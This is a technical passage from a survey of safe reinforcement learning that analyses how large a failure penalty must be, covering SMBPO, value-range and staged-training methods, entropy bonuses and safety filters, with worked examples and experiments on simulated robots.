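1. The agent runs one episode with its current policy, and the program stores every step.
2. The program retrains several neural networks that predict the next state and reward.
3. It finds the lowest and highest rewards observed so far and puts them into the bound from the range of rewards, along with H.
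4. Starting from stored states, it imagines trajectories of H steps and uses them, together with the real steps, to train the value function. Every unsafe state has a value of minus the one-off penalty.
5. It shifts the policy toward actions with higher values.

The penalty depends much more on the lowest reward than on the highest. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, raising the highest observed reward by 1 adds about 10.6 to the penalty, while lowering the lowest by 1 adds about 110.6. One clumsy movement can therefore raise the penalty more than discovering a much faster gait.

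The penalty can also be too small until the agent has experienced the highest and lowest rewards. Suppose all rewards so far lie between 0 and 1, which gives a penalty of about 10.6, and safe walking is worth 20. The agent then discovers a sprint that earns 5 per step for ten steps before a fall. Even after the penalty, the sprint is worth about 38, so it is a better choice than walking. Only after this episode does the program raise the penalty to about 53, which makes the sprint worth nothing and walking the better choice.

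The delay H is also the length of the imagined trajectories. Thomas and colleagues say that H should ideally exceed the true delay, but prediction errors build up over longer trajectories. The formula doesn't require the two lengths to be equal, so a designer could use a long delay in the formula and short imagined trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues' safety proof for a learned model assumes that the model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent judges each action by the worst of them. An unsafe action is always worth less than r_min/(1 − γ), so if the best action's worst-case value is at least that high, the action must be safe. For rewards between 0 and 1, the cut-off is zero. Their implementation averages over the predictions instead, which the proof doesn't cover, because the worst case was too conservative and probably harmed exploration.

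The 2021 experiments with SMBPO used four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant and Humanoid without their survival bonuses, and a version of HalfCheetah whose head must not touch the ground. They used H = 10 because it worked slightly better than 5, and averaged five training runs for each algorithm.

SMBPO earned returns similar to or higher than those of four safe-learning algorithms that had no model of the robot, with a fraction of their safety violations. Part of that advantage could have come from having a model. The same kind of model-based algorithm with a penalty of zero is a closer comparison, and it learned about as efficiently as SMBPO but had more violations.

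Thomas and colleagues also tested several fixed penalties, set by hand. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations during training, but the agent took longer to learn to collect reward. Learning slowed because a strongly penalized agent explores more cautiously; the larger penalties did not change the best safe policy.

### Later uses of the same formula

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the formula in an algorithm that needs no model of the dynamics. It also recalculates the penalty from observed rewards, but adds a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of failure. The algorithm reduces positive rewards as this estimate rises and multiplies negative rewards by it, which brings them close to zero when the estimate is low.

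Both changes make failure less attractive, because an agent heading for failure receives less reward on the way and a safe agent loses less by continuing. But they also change the task. If the multiplier is 1 and the estimated risk is 0.02, an energy penalty of 0.5 shrinks to 0.01, so a safe agent has little reason to save energy.

Honari and colleagues report that, in seven simulated robot tasks, their method had considerably fewer violations than six others, with higher or competitive returns. The tests used the safety critic and the penalty together, so the results don't show how much the formula contributed.

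*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the comparison to offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, and uses it to find an upper limit on the estimated value of unsafe actions. Its proposition takes the lowest and highest rewards from the H steps before failure. A safe agent continues beyond those steps, so the argument also requires that the agent's later rewards be no lower than that minimum.

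### The range of value estimates

The procedure of Nangue Tasse and colleagues doesn't need an estimate of the delay. It works with any learning algorithm that estimates state values, and it starts with the lowest and highest rewards and values all set to zero. At each step:

1. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the program updates the lowest and highest rewards.
2. The program updates the lowest and highest values, using the current state's estimated value and the reward extremes.
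3. It sets the penalty to the highest value minus the lowest, or to the size of the lowest reward if that is larger.
4. If the agent has entered an unsafe state, the program replaces its reward with minus the penalty.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy and the value estimates.

The rule simplifies the Minmax formula, which multiplies the range of rewards by the longest expected run and divides by the controllability. Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the product with the range of the agent's value estimates and set the controllability to 1. The range of estimates can be much smaller than the product, because the product covers the worst and best conceivable runs, while the estimates describe the policy the agent is learning.

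For example, in the deterministic chain-walk, the goal is two moves away and the unsafe state is one. An ordinary move has a reward of −1, so the penalty starts at 1. Going straight to the unsafe state is then worth −1, and going to the goal is worth −2. If the agent learns these values accurately, the starting state is worth −1 and the highest value is still 0, so the penalty stays at 1. The threshold is 2, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe state. If the value estimates also allow for random exploration, the penalty rises toward 2, but only errors in the estimates could push it past 2.

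### How the penalty can feed back into itself

In other tasks, the same rule can make the penalty grow without limit, because the value estimates already include the penalty. Suppose the highest value is 1, and in some state the agent fails on the next step whatever it does. With a penalty of p, that state's value is −p. The rule then sets the penalty to 1 + p, which lowers the state's value to −(1 + p), and the next penalty is 2 + p. The penalty rises by 1 each time the value estimate adjusts to the previous increase.

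The penalty stops growing if no state makes failure certain. If the agent fails from the worst state with probability q and otherwise earns nothing, the penalty settles at 1/(1 − q), which is 2 when q is 0.5 and 10 when q is 0.9.

Estimation errors can also raise the penalty permanently, because the program keeps the most extreme values it has estimated. If a neural network briefly gives one state a value of 500, the penalty will be at least 500 for the rest of training. This slows learning and, if every policy has some risk of failure, can make the optimal policy too cautious.

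Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on some of this growth. When chance matters, the controllability is below 1 and the penalty should be larger. They expect accidental failures to lower the value estimates, which raises the penalty. But the growth depends on how often the agent fails, while the required penalty depends on the difference in risk between policies. In the earlier choice among three routes, the penalty had to exceed 70,000 to make the least risky route optimal. If the run ends after that one choice, this rule gives a penalty of about 100, and the agent takes the fastest and most dangerous route.

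### The lava and Safety Gym experiments

The 2023 tests began with a small grid containing a goal, a wall and a square of lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 at each step. A random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.25. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

They compared the learned penalty with fixed rewards for entering the lava, from 0 to −5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced failure rate and training time well.

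The learned penalty also rose with the slip probability, which they take as evidence that randomness calls for a larger penalty. But the feedback could produce the same rise even if the task didn't need a larger penalty, because more slips cause more failures, which lower the value estimates and so raise the penalty.

The larger tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In one task, a robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and it earned reward for moving toward each goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that a collision ended the run with a reward of −1. They added their penalty to a standard algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and compared it with plain TRPO and two algorithms that enforce a cost budget.

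| Safety Gym task | Runs averaged | Setting | Result with the learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hazards, collision ends the run | 10 | Cost limit of 0 for the budget algorithms | Much lower failure rate than all three alternatives, but lower returns |
| One large hazard | 5 | Three levels of random action | Little change in failure rate or return |
| Several hazards, run continues after a collision | Not stated | Cost limit of 25 for the budget algorithms | Fewer violations during training, but difficulty earning reward safely |

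The paper presents the failure rates as curves and calls the reduction in the first task dramatic. In that task, where runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, the other algorithms earned more reward by heading quickly for the goals, often colliding on the way.

Plain TRPO kept the collision reward of −1, and none of the alternatives used a larger fixed penalty. So the first test suggests that a larger penalty helped, but it doesn't show that the range of values is a good way to choose the penalty. The last test falls outside the theory, which assumes that entering an unsafe state ends the run.

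In their 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the agent learned a short or a long safe route depending on the amount of noise.

### Solving easier problems first

Ni and colleagues study tasks with a deadline. The agent must reach a goal within t_max steps without breaking a safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from other robots. The agent receives a reward α for success and a penalty, which they write as λ, for a violation, and either one ends the run. A guidance reward with weight β encourages the agent to approach the goal.

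Their procedure has three stages:

1. Ignore the safety rule and train the agent to reach the goal as quickly as possible. This gives t_c, the shortest time in which any run succeeds.
2. Restore the safety rule, with a penalty above αγ^(t_c − t_max), and again train for speed. This gives a safe policy, which the designer runs to find the highest total cost, τ, that it incurs on the way to the goal.
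3. Train on the real objective, such as using little fuel, without discounting or guidance. The penalty must exceed α, and the weight on fuel or other costs must be smaller than α/τ, so that a safe success is always worth more than zero.

The agent keeps what it has learned from one stage to the next. By the third stage it can reach the goal safely, so it no longer needs guidance.

The second-stage penalty bound compares the earliest possible success with the latest possible penalty. An unsafe agent collects a success reward worth at most α discounted over t_c steps, and receives a penalty discounted over at most t_max steps. A penalty above αγ^(t_c − t_max) outweighs the reward. With α = 1, γ = 0.95, t_c = 10 and t_max = 50, the bound is 0.95^(−40), or about 7.8.

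This bound is higher than the task requires. A violation ends the run, so the agent can receive both the success reward and the penalty only by breaking the rule on the step when it arrives. Both then have the same discount, so a penalty of 1 cancels the success reward and is enough, as long as the guidance reward stays below its own limit. The extra margin also makes errors in t_c fairly harmless. If the first stage finds a shortest time of 15 steps instead of 10, the bound falls only to about 6.0, still above 1.

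The margin doesn't account for random outcomes. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 steps but ends in a collision on the last step in 1 per cent of runs, while a safe route takes 40 steps. Because arriving early is worth so much more, the penalty has to exceed about 78 to make the safe route better. Ni and colleagues prove their results only for systems without noise and leave random disturbances to future work.

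### The limit on guidance rewards

The guidance reward in the second stage must not persuade the agent to finish later than necessary. If each step's guidance, before weighting, is between −ρ and ρ, the discounted total over a run is at most

βρ(1 − γ^t_max)/(1 − γ)

in either direction. Two policies can differ by twice this amount. Finishing one step sooner raises the discounted success reward by at least αγ^t_max(1 − γ). Guidance can't reverse the order of two safe policies if the first difference is smaller than the second, which gives

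β < αγ^t_max(1 − γ)²/[2ρ(1 − γ^t_max)].

With the same numbers as before and ρ = 1, β must be below about 0.0001. The total guidance over a run is then less than 0.002, compared with a success reward of 1. A reward that small may do little to help an agent that hasn't yet found the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this compromise because its effect on the return cancels, whatever its size.

### The multi-agent experiment

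Ni and colleagues tested the method on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks within 25 steps while staying more than 0.3 apart. They set α to 10 and γ to 0.99, and used three random seeds. The agents trained for 30 million steps without the distance rule, then 20 million with a minimum distance of 0.25 and another 20 million with the full 0.3.

| Change from a penalty of 12.5 and a guidance weight of 0.035 | Reported effect |
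|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.25 | More collisions |
| Penalty of 125 | No rise in collisions, but more failures to cover the landmarks and longer runs |
| Guidance weight of 0.35 | More failures to cover the landmarks and longer runs |
| No guidance in the last two stages | Similar averages, but more variation |

The penalty of 12.5 satisfies the bound if the fastest possible run takes at least three steps. The extra collisions at a penalty of 1.25 probably came from incomplete learning, since a collision before arrival forfeits the success reward and a collision on arrival is worthwhile only if it saves at least 14 steps.

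The guidance weight of 0.035 exceeds the published limit, although Ni and colleagues describe it as close to the limit. With these settings, the formula gives a limit of 0.00175/ρ. Their guidance function exceeds 1 when the agents cover the landmarks, so ρ is also greater than 1 and the weight was more than 20 times too large for the guarantee. The good results with that weight are evidence about training, but they don't test the theorem.

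In a second task, the agents had to make as few moves as possible. A penalty of 10.5, just above the success reward, worked better than either 1.05, which led to more collisions, or 105, which led to more moves. The complete method also outperformed an existing reward design in the first task. That design had no staged training and didn't end runs early, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

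### Penalties that researchers still set by hand

None of the three papers compares its penalty with one calculated by another of these procedures, and later work often uses no such procedure. For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents penalized either 1 or 1,000 for each step that takes them outside the safe set. Without an estimate of the threshold, a reader can't tell whether either penalty is above it.

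*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested several penalties for violating constraints. Without a penalty, the agent violated them in 82.8 per cent of training steps. The best penalty, 0.1, reduced this to 67.0 per cent, and larger penalties did worse. A safety filter that corrected the agent's actions during training reduced violations to 0.22 per cent of steps. These figures include the agent's early mistakes, so they don't show how large a penalty must be for an optimal policy to avoid violations.

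### Checking a chosen penalty

However a designer arrives at a penalty, they can test it by comparing runs that fail with runs that don't. For a deterministic task, the test applies the exact condition from earlier, p > (G − V)/γᵗ, to recorded runs:

1. Choose a range of viable starting states, including some where the agent has only just enough room to recover.
2. Train an agent without a failure penalty. For each run that fails, record its discounted return G and the step t at which it fails. If failure doesn't end the run, G must include everything the agent earns afterward.
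3. Run the best available safe controller from the same starting states and record its return V.
4. Calculate (G − V)/γᵗ for each failing run. Set the penalty above the highest result, retrain the agent and look for new ways of failing.

The last step matters because the best failing run without a penalty may not be the one that needs the largest penalty. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the safe return is 0. One run earns 10 and fails after 5 steps, and another earns 9.5 and fails after 50. The first is better without a penalty, and a penalty of about 10.5 is enough to offset its gain. At a penalty of 11, the first run has a negative return, but the second still has a return of about 2.8. The penalty has to exceed about 15.7 to rule out both.

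If the designer can't match failing and safe runs from the same starting state, they can be cautious by comparing the best failing run with the worst safe run across all starting states, and assuming the longest delay. The table gives an example with γ = 0.99.

| Starting state | Best failing return, G | Steps before failure, t | Safe return, V | Required penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 25 | 7.5 |
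| B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 11.1 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 8 | 21.9 |
| Cautious combination | 30 | 60 | 2 | 51.2 |

A poor safe controller makes V too low, so the calculated penalty is larger than necessary. But a poor search for failing runs makes G too low or misses long delays, so the penalty can be too small. The search for failures therefore deserves more effort.

When failure depends on chance, the designer has to compare average returns and failure rates instead of single runs. Rare failures are hard to measure because a policy that never fails in 1,000 test runs could still have a failure probability of about 0.3 per cent. At a penalty of 25, that risk lowers the policy's average undiscounted return by 0.075, so a small gain in reward could outweigh it.

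The designer should also replay a recorded failure through the training program and confirm that its return is G − γᵗp. This check can reveal that the program applies the penalty only once instead of at every step, or removes it by replacing negative rewards with zero.

A change to the reward can make a sufficient penalty too small, so the penalty needs to be checked again after each change. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 25 for the task in the table, then increases the reward for speed. If this raises the failing return from state C to 30 and leaves the safe return at 8, the required penalty rises from 21.9 to 40.2. Changes to the discount factor, the control rate or the rule for ending a run can also raise the required penalty, even if the reward function stays the same.

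## Why a sufficient penalty may still leave a trained agent unsafe

A penalty above the threshold makes every unsafe policy suboptimal, but training doesn't always produce an optimal policy. The agent's neural network may estimate values badly, or the agent may experience too few failures to learn from them. Some training objectives also reward random actions, including unsafe ones.

### One network for safe and unsafe states

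The threshold theorems treat the value of each state as a separate number, so lowering the value of a doomed state doesn't affect a viable state next to it. A neural network calculates all values from the same parameters, so training that lowers the value of a doomed state tends to lower the values of similar states too, including viable ones.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an agent chooses between a safe route worth 10 and a doomed path that earns 1 per step for 100 steps before it fails. With a failure penalty of p, the doomed path is worth 63.4 − 0.366p, so if the agent's values are exact, it prefers the safe route once p exceeds about 146. Suppose, however, that the network doesn't distinguish the start of the safe route from nearby states where failure is immediate, and assigns them all their average value.

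| Share of the averaged states that fail at once | Estimated value of the safe route | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 146 |
| 10% | 9 − 0.1p | 204 |
| 30% | 7 − 0.3p | 854 |
| 50% | 5 − 0.5p | no penalty is enough |

In the last row, a larger penalty lowers the estimate for the safe route faster than it lowers the value of the doomed path, so it makes the agent's mistake worse. Real networks don't average this crudely, but the example shows that an approximation can raise the threshold or leave no penalty large enough.

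A large penalty also affects which values the network learns accurately. Training usually minimizes squared error. A 5 per cent error in a value of −1,000 adds 2,500 to the total, while an error of 10 in the value of a viable state adds only 100. Training therefore mainly corrects the values of doomed states, even though the agent's choice between two safe actions may depend on a difference of 1 or 2.

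In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for a learned value function, but they expect the smallest sufficient one to work best in practice, as it does in classical optimization. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints of Safety Gym tasks and outperformed algorithms designed for cost budgets, so a penalty can work even when the value function is learned.

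### Learning from rare failures

As the agent improves, it fails less often and so receives the penalty less often. Many algorithms estimate the effect of a policy change by averaging over a batch of runs, and rare, large penalties make that average noisy. In each row of this table, the penalty lowers the average return by 1.

| Penalty | Probability of failure | Runs needed to estimate the average loss to within about 0.1 | Chance that 100 runs include no failure |
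|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 900 | almost none |
| 100 | 1% | 9,900 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99,900 | 90% |

In the last row, nine out of ten batches contain no failure, so the agent learns only from the rewards and may drift toward riskier behaviour. The tenth batch pushes it strongly away from everything it did in the failed run, including actions unrelated to the failure.

Raising the penalty further may not help, because many training programs limit the size of each update. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, for example, caps the length of the gradient at 5. Once the penalty pushes the gradient past such a cap, a larger penalty changes only the gradient's direction.

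A large penalty can also stop the agent from practising near danger. Suppose a narrow passage earns 10 more than a detour, and a fully trained agent never fails in it. Early in training, the agent fails in one attempt out of five, so with a failure penalty of p the passage is worth 10 − 0.2p more than the detour. If p is above 50, the agent abandons the passage before learning to use it safely. If another part of the task needs a penalty of 200, no fixed penalty is large enough for that part and small enough for the agent to learn the passage.

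This makes the agent too cautious, which can also make it less safe. An agent that stays away from the boundary collects little data there, so its value estimates for those states remain poor. If a gust of wind then pushes it toward the boundary, it may not have learned how to recover.

Adjusting the penalty during training avoids fixing one value in advance, but the adjustment can lag behind the agent's behaviour. Belouadah and colleagues describe this problem in algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier under a cost budget. The agent behaves unsafely while the multiplier is too small and becomes too cautious once the multiplier has grown, so its behaviour can swing between the two during training.

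They also point out that the right correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the cost exceeds the budget by g and its slope is k, the shortest step back to the budget has length g/k. An ordinary gradient step on a hinge penalty has a length proportional to k, so it grows with the slope when it should shrink. For example, suppose g is 0.1 and the step length is 0.05k. At a slope of 1, the step is 0.05, half the 0.1 needed. At a slope of 10, the step is 0.5 and overshoots, since only 0.01 is needed. Belouadah and colleagues divide their correction by the square of the slope, which makes its length proportional to g/k.

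### Why an entropy bonus rules out exact safety

The remaining problem would exist even with perfect value estimates and unlimited data. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) use the entropy bonus described earlier, which rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it chooses among four actions with equal probability.

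In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues study an agent that maximizes the expected value of

G + αS − pρ,

where G is the return before the penalty, S is the discounted sum of the entropy at each step, and ρ is the discounted cost of failing. The temperature, α, sets how much the entropy is worth. Let q(a) be the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, including later entropy and penalties. The optimal policy takes action a with probability

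exp(q(a)/α) / Σ exp(q(b)/α),

where the sum covers all available actions b. An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability. If a safe action is worth 10 more than the only alternative, which is unsafe, the agent takes the unsafe action 0.005 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 5. Raising p shrinks these probabilities but can't remove them.

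Massiani and colleagues therefore replace exact safety with δ-safety. A policy is δ-safe if, in every viable state, it gives each action that leads out of the viability kernel a probability of at most δ. Like the cut-off for acceptable risk described earlier, this limit applies to single actions, not whole runs.

Their Theorem 2 covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. For any temperature above zero and any δ and ε above zero, however small, there is a finite penalty above which two things hold:

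- The optimal policy is δ-safe.
- In viable states, the probability of each safe action differs by less than ε from its probability in the constrained problem, where the agent has the same entropy bonus but can't take unsafe actions.

The proof of the first part gives a formula for a sufficient penalty. Let U be an upper limit on the return, V a lower limit on the return of some safe policy, and E an upper limit on S. Let w be the smallest weight that discounting can leave on the penalty after an unsafe action. An unsafe action is then worth at most U + αE − pw, while a safe one is worth at least V. The probability of the unsafe action is at most the exponential of the difference divided by α, which is below δ if

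p > [U − V + α(E + ln(1/δ))]/w.

The published definition of w leaves out a factor of γ, which can make the penalty slightly too small when failure comes later than the unsafe action. The second part of the theorem has no such formula, because its proof shows only that the two policies converge as p grows.

In the grid with the cliff, γ is 0.95, there are four actions, and the penalty applies as soon as the agent steps off the edge. U is 0, because no reward is positive, and V is −20, the value of losing 1 per step forever. E is ln 4/(1 − γ), or about 27.7. (The proof uses a limit four times as large, which is valid but looser than necessary.) These are the resulting penalties:

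| Temperature | δ = 1% | δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 24 |
| 1 | 52 | 57 |
| 4 | 149 | 168 |

Requiring unsafe actions to be a hundred times rarer adds little to the bound, because their probability falls exponentially as the penalty grows. Raising the temperature adds much more, because it makes the agent less sensitive to differences in value and increases the value of the entropy it can collect after failing. In this grid, an agent that has gone over the cliff stays there forever, but it can still collect entropy by choosing randomly among four actions that do nothing.

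### How the temperature acts

With a large enough penalty, a higher temperature keeps the agent farther from danger, as in the earlier cliff and pendulum examples. Only three of the four actions beside the cliff are safe, so a safe agent's entropy there is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, compared with ln 4, or about 1.39, in open ground. The agent therefore gives up some reward to stay where it has more safe choices. Massiani and colleagues prove that the total entropy of the best safe policy never falls as the temperature rises.

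Any fixed penalty is too small if SAC's temperature, which weights its entropy bonus, is high enough. A penalty calculated for an agent without that bonus could therefore be too small for one trained with SAC.

One remedy is to train with random actions but deploy the mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action. With four actions, the most probable one has a probability of at least 25 per cent. If the policy is δ-safe with δ below 25 per cent, that action can't be unsafe. The mode can therefore be exactly safe even though the policy is not.

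When failure ends the run, the agent loses all its future entropy bonuses. Massiani and colleagues describe this loss as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. That is true when entropy is positive, as it always is for a random choice among finitely many actions. For continuous actions such as torques, the usual entropy formula can give a negative number. For example, a uniform choice within a range of 0.1 has an entropy of about −2.3. At a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that always acted this way would lose a discounted total of about 230. Failing early would avoid that loss, so the extra penalty becomes a reward for failing.

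### Tests with a pendulum and a hopping robot

Massiani and colleagues used SAC to train agents for the pendulum and the one-legged hopping robot described earlier, with 25 random seeds at each of ten temperatures. They then ran the mode of each policy for 100 episodes. To test robustness, they added random disturbances to the actions, which the agents had not faced in training. The table shows the average percentage of episodes without a failure at four of the temperatures. The pendulum's controls range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1, so the largest disturbance for each is as large as its strongest control.

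| Temperature | Pendulum, none | Pendulum, up to 1 | Pendulum, up to 2 | Hopper, none | Hopper, up to 0.5 | Hopper, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 83 | 48 |

Higher temperatures generally made the agents much more robust but lowered their returns. At the lowest temperature, the pendulum agents never failed without disturbances, but they usually failed when the disturbances reached half the motor's strength. The threshold theorems guarantee only that agents avoid failure under training conditions, and doing so gave these agents little protection under other conditions.

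The hopper sometimes failed even without disturbances. At a temperature of 0.4, the average success rate was 96 per cent and the standard deviation across seeds was 20 percentage points. These figures would result if one agent always failed and the other 24 never did. Massiani and colleagues attribute the large differences between hopper runs to suboptimal solutions found in training.

These tests varied the temperature and kept the penalty fixed, so they don't measure a threshold. The hopper's penalty was 500 according to the description of the experiment but 300 according to the list of settings. Both tasks have continuous states and actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

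### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares two penalties more directly. Its own method, PS2-RL, trains a SAC agent with a filter that corrects unsafe actions. For comparison, Yun, Li and Azizan trained SAC agents without the filter, penalizing each unsafe step by 1 or 1,000. The tasks, starting states and most other settings were the same. They trained ten agents of each kind and tested each in 1,000 episodes.

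In both tasks, the agent has an incentive to break the rules because its target path leaves the safe set. In the first, a simple vehicle's target path swings 2.5 metres to each side, but its lane extends only 1.8 metres. In the second, a four-rotor drone's target path is a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but the ceiling is at 3 metres.

| Task | Agent | Episodes with no violation | Typical tracking error | Largest violation |
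|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | none |
| Vehicle | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | none |
| Drone | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Drone | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m | none |

For the vehicle, a penalty of 1 would have been too small even with perfect training. The reward falls by 50 × (e/1.8)² per step, where e is the sideways distance from the curve. At the peak of the curve, a vehicle at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres away and loses about 7.6 per step. Its average loss while the curve is outside the lane is at least 4 per step. A vehicle that follows the curve loses only the penalty of 1 per step, so an optimal agent leaves the lane.

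The agents trained with a penalty of 1,000 had a different problem. They stayed in the lane but tracked much worse than they had to. Weighting the reported errors for position, speed and heading as the reward does gives an average loss of about 22 per step for these agents and about 5 for PS2-RL. Neither received any penalties, so the PS2-RL policy also scores better on the penalized reward that the other agents were trying to maximize. The penalty therefore didn't make their poor tracking optimal, and their caution was a failure of training.

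Training error probably also explains the drone's rare violations at a penalty of 1,000. Rising 4 millimetres above the ceiling barely brings the drone closer to its loop, so the violation is very unlikely to have been worth the penalty.

The comparison can't locate either threshold, because no penalty between 1 and 1,000 was tested. The vehicle's reward suggests that its threshold from ordinary starting states is nearer 10 than 1,000, and a penalty in that range might have given better tracking without violations. The penalties also recur while an agent is outside the safe set and stop if it returns.

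### Blocking unsafe actions instead

A safety filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones removes the need for a penalty. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, 2026) consider a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the viability kernel. They prove that an agent that starts in the kernel and trains with this filter never fails, even during training, whatever algorithm it uses. Algorithms that converge without the filter also converge with it. An optimal policy learned for the filtered task earns as much reward as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place when the policy runs.

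Building a perfect filter requires knowing exactly which actions are safe, and a designer often chooses a penalty because nobody knows this. A stricter filter can be built with less knowledge and still prevents failure, but it may also block the best safe policy. When Yun, Li and Azizan replaced the learned recovery controller in their vehicle's filter with a simpler one that could recover from fewer states, the tracking error rose from 0.53 to 0.97 metres. Their filter also relies on a known model of the dynamics, and it has to stay in place after training. When they switched it off for their best drone agent, the drone flew through the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes.
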